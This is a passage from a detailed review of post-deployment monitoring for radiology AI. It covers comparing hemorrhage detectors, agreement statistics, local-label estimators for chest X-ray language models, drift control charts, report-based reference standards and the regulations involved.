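A hospital that buys a second detector doesn't have to train one, and commercial detectors usually have the regulatory clearance that research networks lack. Several studies have run competing intracranial hemorrhage (ICH) detectors on the same scans, but they did so to rank the detectors rather than to test one as a monitor for another.

In *Real-world multimetric comparison of four commercial artificial intelligence solutions*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested four products approved in South Korea on 436 emergency head CTs from a Seoul hospital. Three neuroradiologists independently read every scan and found 52 with an acute bleed. Some patients had more than one type of bleed. Subarachnoid bleeds lie in the fluid-filled space around the brain. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

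| Product | Missed bleeds (of 52) | Missed subarachnoid bleeds (of 28) | Missed bleeds in brain tissue (of 30) | False positives (of 384 clean scans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JLK-ICH | 5 | 3 | 1 | 35 |
| HyperInsight-ICH | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Heuron-ICH | 4 | 0 | 4 | 27 |
| AVIEW NeuroCAD | 8 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

The main text doesn't report how many scans any two products disagreed on, but these totals limit what the number could be. JLK-ICH and HyperInsight-ICH must have disagreed on between 34 and 46 scans (8% to 11%), mostly because of JLK-ICH's false positives. HyperInsight-ICH and AVIEW NeuroCAD disagreed on between 7 and 19 (2% to 4%).

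The totals also show that the choice of second model matters. Heuron-ICH found all 28 subarachnoid bleeds, including the four that HyperInsight-ICH missed, so as a monitor it would have caught at least four of HyperInsight-ICH's five missed bleeds. It would also have raised 26 or 27 false alarms, so about one flag in seven would have marked a real miss. AVIEW NeuroCAD would have raised at most five false alarms on the same answers, but it also missed four subarachnoid bleeds. If those were the same four, it would have caught at most one of HyperInsight-ICH's misses.

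Heuron-ICH's perfect record could be partly luck, because there were so few bleeds. By the rule of three, its true miss rate for subarachnoid bleeds could be as high as 11%. The team also excluded 116 scans with motion, metal, previous skull surgery, tumor bleeding or bleeds of mixed age, and the products might well have disagreed more often on these.

Each of the four products missed between 17% and 35% of the bleeds below 10 mL but none above. (The paper gives volumes in cubic millimeters but presumably means milliliters, since its average of 33 would otherwise be a bleed about 4 mm across.) These rates imply that about 23 of the 52 bleeds were small. Because the products missed only small bleeds, any two would share about 2.3 times as many misses as they would if their misses were independent across all 52, even if their misses were otherwise unrelated.

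### Which product is right when two disagree

Aidoc has posted a summary of a study comparing its bleed detector with Viz.ai's on 1,192 head CTs from an academic medical center. The two products disagreed on 87 scans (7.3%). Radiologists reviewed these scans and found a bleed in 43, so the positive result was correct about half the time. Aidoc's detector probably found nearly all of the 43, since its reported sensitivity was 99.2% and Viz.ai's was 68.7%. Aidoc's also had more false positives, with a specificity of 96.8% compared with 99.6%.

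One reason for caution is that a vendor published the study and its own product performed better. Another is that the radiologists reviewed only the disagreements. A bleed that both products missed would count as a clean scan, so the study provides little evidence about shared errors. If there were ten such bleeds, Aidoc's sensitivity would be about 93%.

Aidoc's software also failed to process ten scans that Viz.ai's analyzed. A monitoring system would have to show staff that the second opinion is missing in such cases. A system like RAPID ICH, which treats the absence of an alert as a negative result, could easily count the failure as agreement.

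In the Stockholm data, the value of a second model depends heavily on which product is the primary model. Järlevi and colleagues found that Aidoc's detector missed 17 bleeds and gave false positives on 39 scans, while the anonymous product AI-B missed 64 and gave false positives on 94. If Aidoc's detector monitored AI-B, it would catch at least 47 of the 64 misses and raise at most 39 false alarms on AI-B's negative results. More than half of its flags would mark real errors, even though only 4.5% of the patients had a bleed. If AI-B monitored Aidoc's detector, it would catch at most 17 misses and raise at least 55 false alarms, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would mark real errors.

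A hospital that owned AI-B and tested Aidoc's product as a monitor would probably do better to switch products. Keeping both products makes more sense when neither is clearly better and their weaknesses differ, as with HyperInsight-ICH and Heuron-ICH.

A low disagreement rate can also make two products look more alike than they are, because most scans are clean and two products can agree on many of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

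κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed share of scans on which the products agree and Pₑ is the share expected if each gave the same number of positive answers at random. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The Aidoc and Viz.ai detectors agreed on 92.7% of scans, but chance alone would produce about 79%, so their kappa is only about 0.65. Kappa still doesn't show which product is right.

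Agreement is harder to measure when products can give more than two answers. *AI detection of knee joint effusion from radiographs* uses kappa to compare two commercial products that look for fluid in the knee, and it counts their doubtful results as abnormal. Counting them as normal could change both the number of disagreements and which product appears to perform better, so a hospital has to decide how to count doubtful results before it starts monitoring.

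### When both training sets are unknown

A hospital that trains its own sub-models knows their training data but not the vendor's, so it can only partly judge the overlap. It can also retrain the sub-models on other scans if they share too many errors with the vendor's detector. If it uses two commercial products instead, it doesn't know what either was trained on and can't change either network. Kim and colleagues think differences in training data probably contributed to the products' different results, which is mildly encouraging, but a hospital can't tell in advance which pairs differ most.

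If the second model is another vendor's product, the hospital can use labelled local scans to measure how often both products get the same scans wrong. An update from either vendor can change this overlap, so the hospital has to repeat the test about twice as often as it would with one product.

A hospital can test products without sharing the test scans with the vendors. In Seoul, all four products ran inside the hospital's own network, and Kim and colleagues report that none of the vendors had used the scans to develop its product. With this arrangement, a hospital could use the same scans to test later versions.

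### A few local labels instead of a second reader

Hospitals face a similar problem with vision-language models that read chest X-rays, since many of these models give a verdict on each finding without a confidence score. In *Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how well a hospital could estimate the reliability of these verdicts from a small number of its own labelled cases. They collected more than 345,000 verdicts on six findings from three models, MedGemma, CheXagent and LLaVA-Med. The X-rays came from three public collections, one each from American intensive-care patients, American outpatients and a Spanish hospital.

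The method sorts a model's verdicts into cells, one for each combination of finding and answer, such as "pneumothorax present" or "pneumothorax absent". With six findings, there are 12 cells per hospital. It then estimates the share of verdicts in each cell that match the hospital's labels. This share is the positive predictive value for "present" cells and the negative predictive value for "absent" cells.

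Yu and colleagues tried budgets of 25, 50, 100 and 200 labelled verdicts. Spread over 12 cells, even 200 labels leave some cells with very few. If both of the labelled verdicts in a cell are right, it would be rash to conclude that the model is always right there. A Beta-Binomial estimator deals with this by pulling each cell's result towards the average of all cells. If y of n labelled verdicts in a cell are right, the estimate is

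P = (y + α) / (n + α + β), with α = μκ and β = (1 − μ)κ.

Here μ is the average share of correct verdicts across cells. The effect is the same as adding κ imaginary verdicts to the cell, with a share μ of them correct.

The data determine κ as well. The method assumes that the true shares follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1. With these α and β, its variance is μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1). Setting this equal to v, the variance observed between cells, gives

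κ = μ(1 − μ)/v − 1,

and Yu and colleagues don't let κ fall below 1. If the cells differ little, v is small, κ is large and the average gets more weight.

For example, if μ is 0.9 and v is 0.015, then κ is 5. If 6 of 10 labelled verdicts in a cell are right, the estimate is (6 + 4.5)/(10 + 5) = 70%, between the local 60% and the average of 90%. If 60 of 100 are right, the estimate is 61%, because the 100 local verdicts greatly outweigh the five imaginary ones. In the study, μ and v came almost entirely from the other two institutions, which had roughly 200 times as much data as the local sample.

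### Scoring the estimates

Yu and colleagues tested an estimator by applying its estimates to the remaining verdicts and calculating the Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the average of (P − c)², where P is the estimate and c is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. A verdict with an estimate of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The score is lowest when each cell's estimate equals the share of its verdicts that are right. In a cell where 80% are right, the best estimate is therefore 0.8, which gives an average of 0.16. The average is above zero because the right and wrong verdicts in the cell all get the same estimate.

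Badly scaled probabilities also worsen the Brier score, but they don't affect the AUROC. In the Seoul study, Heuron-ICH's probabilities separated bleeds from clean scans very well, with an AUROC of 0.97, but their Brier score was 0.15. Giving every scan a probability of 12%, the prevalence, would have given a better score, about 0.105.

Yu and colleagues compared fixed estimators with adaptive selection, in which a program picks the most promising of seven estimators for each new hospital. The program chooses by treating each of the other two hospitals in turn as the new one. These comparisons used only MedGemma and CheXagent, because LLaVA-Med's answers didn't depend on the image. LLaVA-Med reported no finding as present in 60,070 verdicts when asked for a statement on every finding, and it answered yes to every yes-or-no question.

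| Method | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always Beta-Binomial | 0.0853 |
| Always logistic regression on local labels only | 0.0855 |
| Adaptive selection | 0.1083 |
| One average for all cells | 0.1177 |
| Best of the seven in each case, chosen with hindsight | 0.0799 |

Adaptive selection probably did badly because each of its practice runs had data from only one other institution, while the real task had data from two. It picked the Beta-Binomial estimator in just 79 of 240 decisions.

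Beta-Binomial did only slightly better than logistic regression, which fits the same kind of cell-by-cell rates without using other hospitals' data. That difference is no reason to prefer Beta-Binomial, because the logistic methods' results changed by more than that when the team used another version of the software. Even the broader advantage of relying on local counts came mostly from the intensive-care collection, and three institutions are too few to establish it firmly.

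The study is stronger evidence for collecting local labels in the first place. Using figures from the other institutions would have put one model's agreement at 97.0% at a hospital where it was actually 60.2%.

### What a rate per cell can't show

A model can match the labels at a high rate without being useful. MedGemma never reported a finding as present in its 21,862 verdicts on the Spanish X-rays when asked for a statement on each finding. More than 90% of these verdicts still matched the labels because every finding was rare in those X-rays.

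The estimates are also less certain than their intervals suggest. Yu and colleagues calculated 95% intervals for the number of correct verdicts in each cell, but only 87.0% of them contained the actual number, and only 78.2% did at the intensive-care hospital. The intervals were too narrow even though they were about 30 percentage points wide on average. The reference labels had errors too. Programs produced them from written reports, and the labels agreed only moderately with a reader who checked 150 studies (κ = 0.50).

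For a radiologist, the main limitation is that every verdict in a cell gets the same estimate, as with RAPID ICH's predictive values. Yu and colleagues could distinguish verdicts within a cell using the models' internal scores, which predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.80 for MedGemma and 0.74 for CheXagent, but a hospital using a black-box classifier doesn't have those scores.

An ICH detector would have only two cells, "yes" and "no", so the Beta-Binomial estimator would add little to simple counting. The estimator might be more useful alongside an agreement monitor, where six agreement levels for each answer make 12 cells. A hospital needs a local error rate for each cell before it can choose thresholds. Some levels will be rare, so pulling their estimated error rates toward the average could make them more stable. Nobody appears to have tried this combination.

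### The designs side by side

| Design | Labels needed | Output | Errors it can catch | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMM | Thousands of labelled scans for training, plus local ones to set thresholds | Agreement level for each scan | Missed bleeds and false positives that at least one sub-model doesn't repeat | Moderate: Fang and colleagues tested two primary models on 2,919 past scans from one hospital |
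| Embedding distance | Diagnoses extracted from existing reports, plus some manual labels to check them | Distance for each scan | Missed bleeds that make a scan look unlike clean ones; no results for false positives | Weak: Carey previews one conference talk and gives no false-positive counts |
| Competitor's detector | None to start, but local labels to measure shared errors | Second "yes" or "no" for each scan | Missed bleeds and false positives that the second product doesn't repeat | Indirect: Järlevi and colleagues and Kim and colleagues compared products but didn't test monitoring |
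| Few local labels | 25 to 200 labelled answers in the study | One estimated rate for each finding and answer | No individual errors, only kinds of answer that are often wrong | Moderate for chest X-rays, none for ICH: Yu and colleagues compared estimators for two models at three institutions |

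## Running the monitor over time in a hospital

An agreement level helps a radiologist judge one scan. A hospital can also track agreement levels over weeks and months to help it notice drift, which is a change in patients, scanners, software or practice that may alter the detector's accuracy. The hospital needs a rule for when to investigate, and it eventually needs to compare the detector's results with the truth, usually taken from the radiologists' written reports.

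### A weekly agreement chart

Suppose a hospital scans 400 heads a week and records the share of scans on which all five sub-models agree with the vendor's detector. In the first few months this share averages 54%, which is what the Stanford counts imply for a department where 5% of patients have a bleed. The weekly figure will vary by chance even if nothing changes. Its standard error is

√(0.54 × 0.46 / 400) = 2.5 percentage points.

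Statistical process control sets limits on how much variation counts as normal. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes it as a method from manufacturing that also suits healthcare. The limits are commonly set three standard errors either side of the average, which here gives 46.5% and 61.5%. A week outside these control limits triggers an alarm. If nothing changes, chance alone will cause a false alarm about once every seven years.

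If a new scanner takes over half the head CTs, and all six models agree on only 36% of its scans, the overall rate falls to 45% and the alarm will probably come within two weeks. A smaller drop, from 54% to 51%, would take about 27 weeks on average to produce a week below the lower limit.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects small lasting changes sooner. Each week, the program subtracts the rate from 52.5%, the midpoint between 54% and 51%, and adds the result to a running total. The total falls when the rate is above 52.5%, but never below zero. The program raises an alarm when the total reaches 10 percentage points.

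| Week | Agreement rate | Change in total | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.0% | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 50.0% | +2.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 53.0% | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 49.5% | +3.0 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 51.0% | +1.5 | 7.0 |
| 6 | 51.5% | +1.0 | 8.0 |
| 7 | 50.0% | +2.5 | 10.5 (alarm) |

None of these weekly rates is near the lower control limit of 46.5%. With a true rate of 51%, the CUSUM takes about seven weeks on average to raise an alarm, and it gives false alarms about as rarely as the control limit does.

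Small hospitals have to wait longer to collect enough scans for each point. The Danish emergency department described earlier scanned about 65 heads a week, so weekly points would have control limits of roughly 35% and 73%. The department would do better to plot one point a month.

The number of scans also matters when a hospital sets a fixed threshold. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, the Royal College of Radiologists (2026) gives an example in which the disagreement rate between AI and radiologists rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, prompting a review. If each audit covered 100 cases, 8% would be just inside the control limits. With 400 cases, the upper limit would be 5.6%, and 8% would be strong evidence of a change.

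The hospital should also chart how many scans the monitor processes, because the agreement rate doesn't show whether scans have stopped arriving. The Mayo Clinic runs 17 imaging algorithms of its own, and Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* that the weekly count for two algorithms dropped to zero. In one case, someone had changed the description that the MRI scanner attached to its images, so the routing software no longer recognized them. In the other, a change in the hospital's computer systems had stopped scans from reaching the algorithm. Before the team began systematic monitoring in 2024, it often learned of missing results from radiologists who were waiting for them.

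### Why the agreement rate can mislead

The agreement rate depends on both the detector and the monitor, so a fall in the rate doesn't show which of them has changed. The table shows invented examples of such changes for a monitor with one sub-model. It uses the earlier formula for disagreement, e + m − 2c, where e and m are the two error rates and c is the rate of shared errors.

| Situation | Detector wrong | Monitor wrong | Both wrong | Disagreement |
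|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5% | 5% | 1% | 8% |
| A vendor update makes the detector worse | 9% | 5% | 1% | 12% |
| A new scanner confuses only the monitor | 5% | 9% | 1% | 12% |
| A new scanner causes the same new errors in both | 9% | 9% | 5% | 8% |
| A vendor update corrects the shared errors | 4% | 5% | 0% | 9% |

Disagreement rises to 12% if either the detector or the monitor gets worse. If both start to make the same new mistakes, disagreement stays at 8%, although the detector's error rate has almost doubled. In the last row, disagreement rises slightly even though the detector has improved.

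The agreement rate can also stay almost the same when the mix of patients changes. In the Stanford test, all five sub-models agreed with the detector on 57% of scans with a bleed and 54% of scans without one. At these rates, if a hospital became a regional stroke center and the share of its scans with a bleed rose from 5% to 15%, the agreement rate would stay between 54% and 55%. The detector's error rate would rise from 5.6% to 9.2%, because this detector errs far more often on scans with a bleed. A separate chart of the detector's "yes" answers would show the change, since their share would nearly double, from 6.5% to 12%.

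After an alarm, a hospital can look for the cause by running a fixed set of old scans through all six models again. The sub-models should give the same answers as before, because their weights haven't changed. If the detector gives different answers, the vendor has changed something. If it doesn't, the new scans probably differ from the old ones, and agreement rates for each scanner may show which scanners are affected.

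*Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) shows how such an investigation might go. Its graph, which may be an illustration rather than real data, plots a score for how far an AI product's outputs on one scanner have moved from their starting pattern. A software update comes in week 6, and the score crosses its threshold in week 7. In week 8, staff partly reverse the update and stop using the product while they fix an error in how the system prepares the images. By week 10, the score is back to normal.

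### Drift monitoring without a second classifier

A hospital can also look directly for drift in the images and the classifier's outputs. *CHEXSTRAY* (Soin, Merkow and colleagues, 2022) describes an early monitor of this kind for chest X-rays. Every day, the monitor compares the last 30 days of X-rays with a reference set from a period when the classifier worked well. It uses information stored with each image (such as the patient's age and the scanner's make), the classifier's raw scores, and a short list of numbers from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images.

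For quantities such as age, the program uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40% of the reference patients but 55% of recent patients are under 60, the gap at that age is 15 points, and the statistic is at least 0.15. For categories such as sex, it uses a chi-square test. It then combines the results into one number:

total = Σ αᵢ (mᵢ − ζᵢ) / ηᵢ

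Here mᵢ is one of the measured differences, and ζᵢ and ηᵢ are its average and standard deviation in normal operation. The weight αᵢ depends on how closely that difference followed the classifier's accuracy in earlier data.

Soin and colleagues tested the method on a year of X-rays from a Spanish hospital. They replaced ordinary X-rays with difficult ones, added side views to a stream meant for frontal views, and inserted X-rays of children. The combined number generally followed the classifier's accuracy, although the program didn't use labels for the new X-rays.

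These changes were large and sudden, which made them easier to detect than changes might be in practice. The difficult X-rays also made detection easier because the team chose them partly by the classifier's own scores, so the pattern of scores was bound to shift. Setting the weights also required labelled data. With a black box, a hospital would have to use the share of "yes" answers instead of the raw scores, and that share changes only when scores cross the vendor's cut-off.

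Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, ran a CUSUM on the outputs of two commercial chest X-ray products, in a simulated deployment with past X-rays from British hospitals. Older patients have more abnormalities, so the program estimates the probability p that the product will report a finding (a "yes") in a patient of that age and sex. To check whether the odds of a "yes" have doubled, it adds ln 2 − ln(1 + p) to a running total for each "yes" and subtracts ln(1 + p) for each "no". If p is 0.1, a "yes" adds 0.60 and a "no" subtracts 0.10. A "yes" therefore adds more to the total when the patient was less likely to get one.

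On 898 X-rays at one site, the charts raised alarms for three findings from one product and one from the other. Some of these alarms may have been due to chance, because the team ran many charts, each set to have a 5% risk of a false alarm. The team lost the corresponding data from the second site because the platform deleted its raw records after 30 days, before the team tried to extract them.

### Radiology reports as a delayed reference standard

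None of these charts measures accuracy, which requires a reference standard. The hospital already has an approximate one in the report a radiologist writes on every scan. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by the American College of Radiology (ACR) and four other societies, accepts the final report as a substitute for the truth in continuous monitoring.

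A language model can read the reports and determine whether each one describes a bleed. A program then compares that answer with the detector's and sends mismatches to a radiologist. In *RADAR (Real-time AI Data Assessment and Reporting)*, Flanders, Lakhani and colleagues describe a prototype they built from off-the-shelf software. It collected results for about 16,000 head CTs from 18 hospitals over nine months.

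A hospital with an agreement monitor could use the same reports to check each sub-model. That would show whether the detector or the monitor had become less accurate, which the agreement rate can't show. It would also give the hospital a current error rate for each agreement level.

Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, tested the approach on 29,766 head CTs from fourteen hospitals. Viz.ai's detector had reported a bleed in 1,469 of them. Eight language models running on local computers, along with GPT-4o, read the impression, which is the summary at the end of each report. The team measured the detector's accuracy against four combinations of these models. The numbers of bleeds in the table below are calculated from the published percentages.

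| Language models used as the reference | Bleeds in the reports | Detector's sensitivity | Detector's PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | about 1,700 | 51% | 59% |
| The three best models | about 1,720 | 53% | 62% |
| At least five of all nine | about 2,090 | 50% | 71% |
| At least four of the eight local models | about 2,360 | 46% | 74% |

The detector and the scans are the same in every row, yet the number of bleeds varies by almost 40% and the PPV by 15 points. A hospital that switched language models halfway through the year could easily mistake the resulting change for drift. It should reread some old reports with the new model before comparing the results. The low sensitivities are also doubtful, because if the language models wrongly found a bleed in 2% of the clean reports, that would add over 500 apparent misses.

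Some of these errors occurred because the instructions to the language models didn't explicitly exclude bleeding under the scalp, which the models often counted as bleeding inside the skull. Other reports were ambiguous or incomplete. Even two radiologists who reviewed 1,726 reports, mostly ones that contradicted the detector, couldn't classify 236 (14%) of them for this reason. For example, if the impression is only "no change", a reader can't tell whether the earlier scan showed a bleed.

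*Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results from a single language model, ChatGPT-4 Turbo. The study covered 332,809 head CTs from 37 American practices, of which Aidoc's detector had flagged 13,569. In 200 randomly selected cases that radiologists reviewed, the language model was always right when it found a bleed in a report, and right 98.8% of the time when it found none.

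In the same review, the odds of a false positive from the detector were about seven times as high on Philips scanners and almost four times as high when the image contained artifacts. A hospital with several makes of scanner could use these differences to decide where to look first after an alarm.

However, the sample was small compared with the 332,809 scans. According to Flanders and colleagues, all 200 cases came from scans the detector had flagged, so the review couldn't show how many bleeds the detector had missed. Carey reports in *Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring* that some of the researchers work for the research arm of Radiology Partners, whose practices supplied the scans.

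Emory University used a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, on its own computers. In *Beyond FDA Clearance* (2024), the team first checked the model on 500 hand-labelled reports, then used it to check two commercial detectors, one on 14,637 head CTs and the other on 8,966 chest scans for pulmonary embolism. The detectors' combined sensitivity was 93% and their specificity 92.3%, according to AuntMinnie's *CMIMI*.

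### An alarm rule for mismatches with reports

Aidoc has published a summary of a study that used mismatches between a detector's answers and radiologists' reports as a drift alarm. The study covered 11,999 chest scans from April 2023 to June 2024, of which 1,285 showed a pulmonary embolism. A language model read the reports, and its reading differed from the detector's answer on 373 scans (3.1%). In 111 of these, the detector flagged a clot that the report did not record. The system sent alerts for 29 of those 111 scans, which no radiologist appeared to have followed up, and four turned out to show real clots that were missing from the report.

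The alarm goes off when the mismatch rate stays outside its 95% confidence interval for seven days in a row. According to the summary, this would reveal a 2–3% loss of specificity in about three weeks. The detector processed only about 26 scans a day, with fewer than one mismatch on average, so the rate is presumably a rolling average over a longer period.

Requiring seven days in a row over the limit prevents most false alarms but makes the rule slow to react to small changes. If the days are assumed to be independent for simplicity, a change that pushes the rate over the limit on 80% of days triggers the alarm after 19 days on average. A change that does so on half of all days takes more than eight months on average.

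### When the reports are wrong or influenced by the AI

In the study by Flanders and colleagues, radiologists saw the detector's answer before they wrote their reports. If a radiologist accepts a wrong answer, the report will agree with it, and the error will count as a correct answer.

The effect can grow over time. As the radiologists studied by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues rejected fewer of the pulmonary embolism detector's positive answers, its PPV, measured against their reports, would have risen from about 70% to 88% even if its accuracy had not changed.

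Luis and colleagues looked for such a trend by asking four readers at each of two sites to accept or reject AI answers in ten sessions over three months. Agreement was stable at one site. At the other, they estimated with a statistical model that agreement rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth. The readers there were more junior and fitted the sessions around their clinical work. They may have become complacent or learned when the software was reliable. The study had no reference standard to distinguish these explanations.

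An agreement monitor could influence the reports too. If a red light leads a radiologist to reject the detector's result, her report will disagree with the detector, and the monitor will appear to have caught an error even if the detector was right.

Bleeds that both the detector and the radiologist miss don't appear in the comparison. Suppose 1,000 patients have a bleed and the detector misses 150. The radiologists miss 30 of those 150 but find all the other bleeds. The reports then show 970 bleeds, of which the detector missed 120, so its sensitivity appears to be 87.6% instead of 85%. In the study by Rohren and colleagues, radiologists who had Aidoc's help had a sensitivity of 93.6%, so they also missed some bleeds.

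One remedy is to run a new detector in shadow mode, where it processes scans but nobody treating the patients sees its answers. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests this as the first phase of an audit. The reports are then independent of the AI, and the hospital gets a clean baseline. This works only before the detector goes into use, or if the hospital temporarily hides the detector's answers again.

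After that, radiologists have to reread some scans without seeing the AI's answer or the first report. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes rereading a random selection of the X-rays that software has classified as normal, because they would otherwise have no report. Rereading also works for scans that already have one. A hospital with an agreement monitor should include unanimous cases in the selection. Later scans and patients' outcomes can also reveal missed bleeds, but a missed bleed may go unrecorded if the patient never returns.

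### Updates, new scanners and computing costs

Even a scanner update can disrupt a detector. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast-screening site where an upgrade to the mammography system tripled the share of women the AI flagged for recall, to nearly half. A new cut-off solved the problem, but if the detector had output only yes or no, only the vendor could have set one.

Updates to the AI product itself can be just as disruptive. In another example from the same guidance, a hospital ran its scans through the old and new versions of a program that measures lung nodules. The two versions found different numbers of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up.

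Updating a hemorrhage detector would also make the monitor's error rates outdated. "Three of five agree" might mean a 10% chance of error with the old version and 20% with the new one. The sub-models could stay the same, but the hospital would have to remeasure the error rate at each agreement level and perhaps choose new thresholds. At 400 scans a week and 5% prevalence, the Stanford thresholds would produce only about five red "yes" answers a week, so collecting 50 would take about ten weeks.

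A new scanner is more likely to require retraining, because the sub-models may not have been trained on images like the ones it produces. The Mayo Clinic had this problem when it introduced photon-counting CT scanners, which can produce larger images and thinner slices than older ones. A program that outlines arteries in the head and neck often failed on the new scanners' images, sometimes after running for more than an hour. Each failure seemed unique, and the team found the pattern only when it reviewed the year's failures together. The team stopped sending the largest images and thinnest slices to the program and developed a new model. In the meantime, specialists had to outline the arteries on those scans by hand, which took a median of 44 minutes instead of 19.

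Cook and colleagues could retrain the program because the clinic had built it. A hospital can retrain its own sub-models but not a vendor's detector. It is also unclear how often an agreement monitor needs retraining. Fang and colleagues list the relative benefits of retraining, recalibrating and adding data as a question for future research.

Thinner slices also require more computation. If the EMM's 30-slice window moves one slice at a time, a 35-slice scan takes 30 network runs (five networks at six window positions each). A 120-slice scan takes 455, about 15 times as many. A hospital that switched to thinner slices might need more graphics processors to give the radiologist the agreement level in time.

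Fang and colleagues haven't published running costs for the EMM. Flanders and colleagues write that several image models would be the ideal check on a commercial detector but are prohibitively expensive, so they use reports instead. They may overstate the expense for a hospital that already has suitable hardware and can use free network weights. But each new finding would need another set of labelled scans and another five networks. A language model that reads reports for bleeds can also read them for lung clots, given new instructions and a new test of its accuracy.

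### Who is expected to monitor

British law makes manufacturers responsible for monitoring their products after sale, and the Royal College of Radiologists expects hospitals to monitor them locally as well. In guidance published in March 2026, the College asks each department to put a named person in charge, compare AI answers with a reference standard, track disagreement between AI and radiologists, and watch for changes in patients and scanners. Much of this is professional guidance rather than law, but since October 2024, regulations on medical radiation have required hospitals to keep a list of the software that helps interpret scans such as X-rays and CTs, including the current version and the year they installed it. Hospitals can use this list to check whether an alarm followed an update.

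Article 26 of the EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires hospitals that use high-risk AI systems to monitor them according to the vendor's instructions and to keep their automatic logs for at least six months. A monitoring platform that deletes its records after 30 days, as the one in the British study did, would be poorly suited to this requirement.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mainly regulates manufacturers. Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA order surveillance of certain devices after they go on sale. Fang and colleagues write that regulators are moving towards overseeing products throughout their life, but that there is still little guidance on real-time monitoring. The joint statement that the ACR signed recommends that hospitals record the characteristics of their scans and patients when they start using a product, and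 retest the product if those characteristics change.

Many hospitals do less than this. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of the hospitals that monitored did not check continuously for drift. Published experience is also scarce. For *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to February 2026 and found 18 studies of clinical AI after development, only some of which covered monitoring in live use.

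Fang and colleagues argue that hospitals can't be solely responsible for this. They want policymakers to consider requiring vendors to enable performance monitoring as a condition of deployment. A vendor with several products would designate at least one core system to enforce safety standards across all of them. Since vendors are often reluctant to reveal how their models work, an independent body might have to oversee the monitoring. For radiology, Fang and colleagues suggest the ACR, which is already developing an accreditation process for AI.

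The proposal does not define "enable". If vendors supplied the monitors, they would be checking their own products, probably with networks trained on much of the same data and prone to the same errors. It would be more useful, and probably cheaper, to require vendors to release each scan's raw score, announce every update in advance and let hospitals rerun old scans.

Accreditation is also a limited way to enforce monitoring. The ACR's existing program evaluates imaging facilities, so it could check that a hospital keeps charts and responds to alarms, but it has no obvious power over a vendor that refuses to cooperate. A strict requirement could also discourage small hospitals from using AI if they couldn't afford the staff and computers to monitor it.

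Luis and colleagues favor a shared platform that monitors products from several vendors, so that hospitals don't have to build a separate system for each product. Each hospital processes its own scans and passes on only summary figures. The platform would be independent of the AI vendors, but the company selling it would have its own commercial interest. Several of the study's authors work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform they tested. The study lists the platform's costs and staffing needs as questions for future research.
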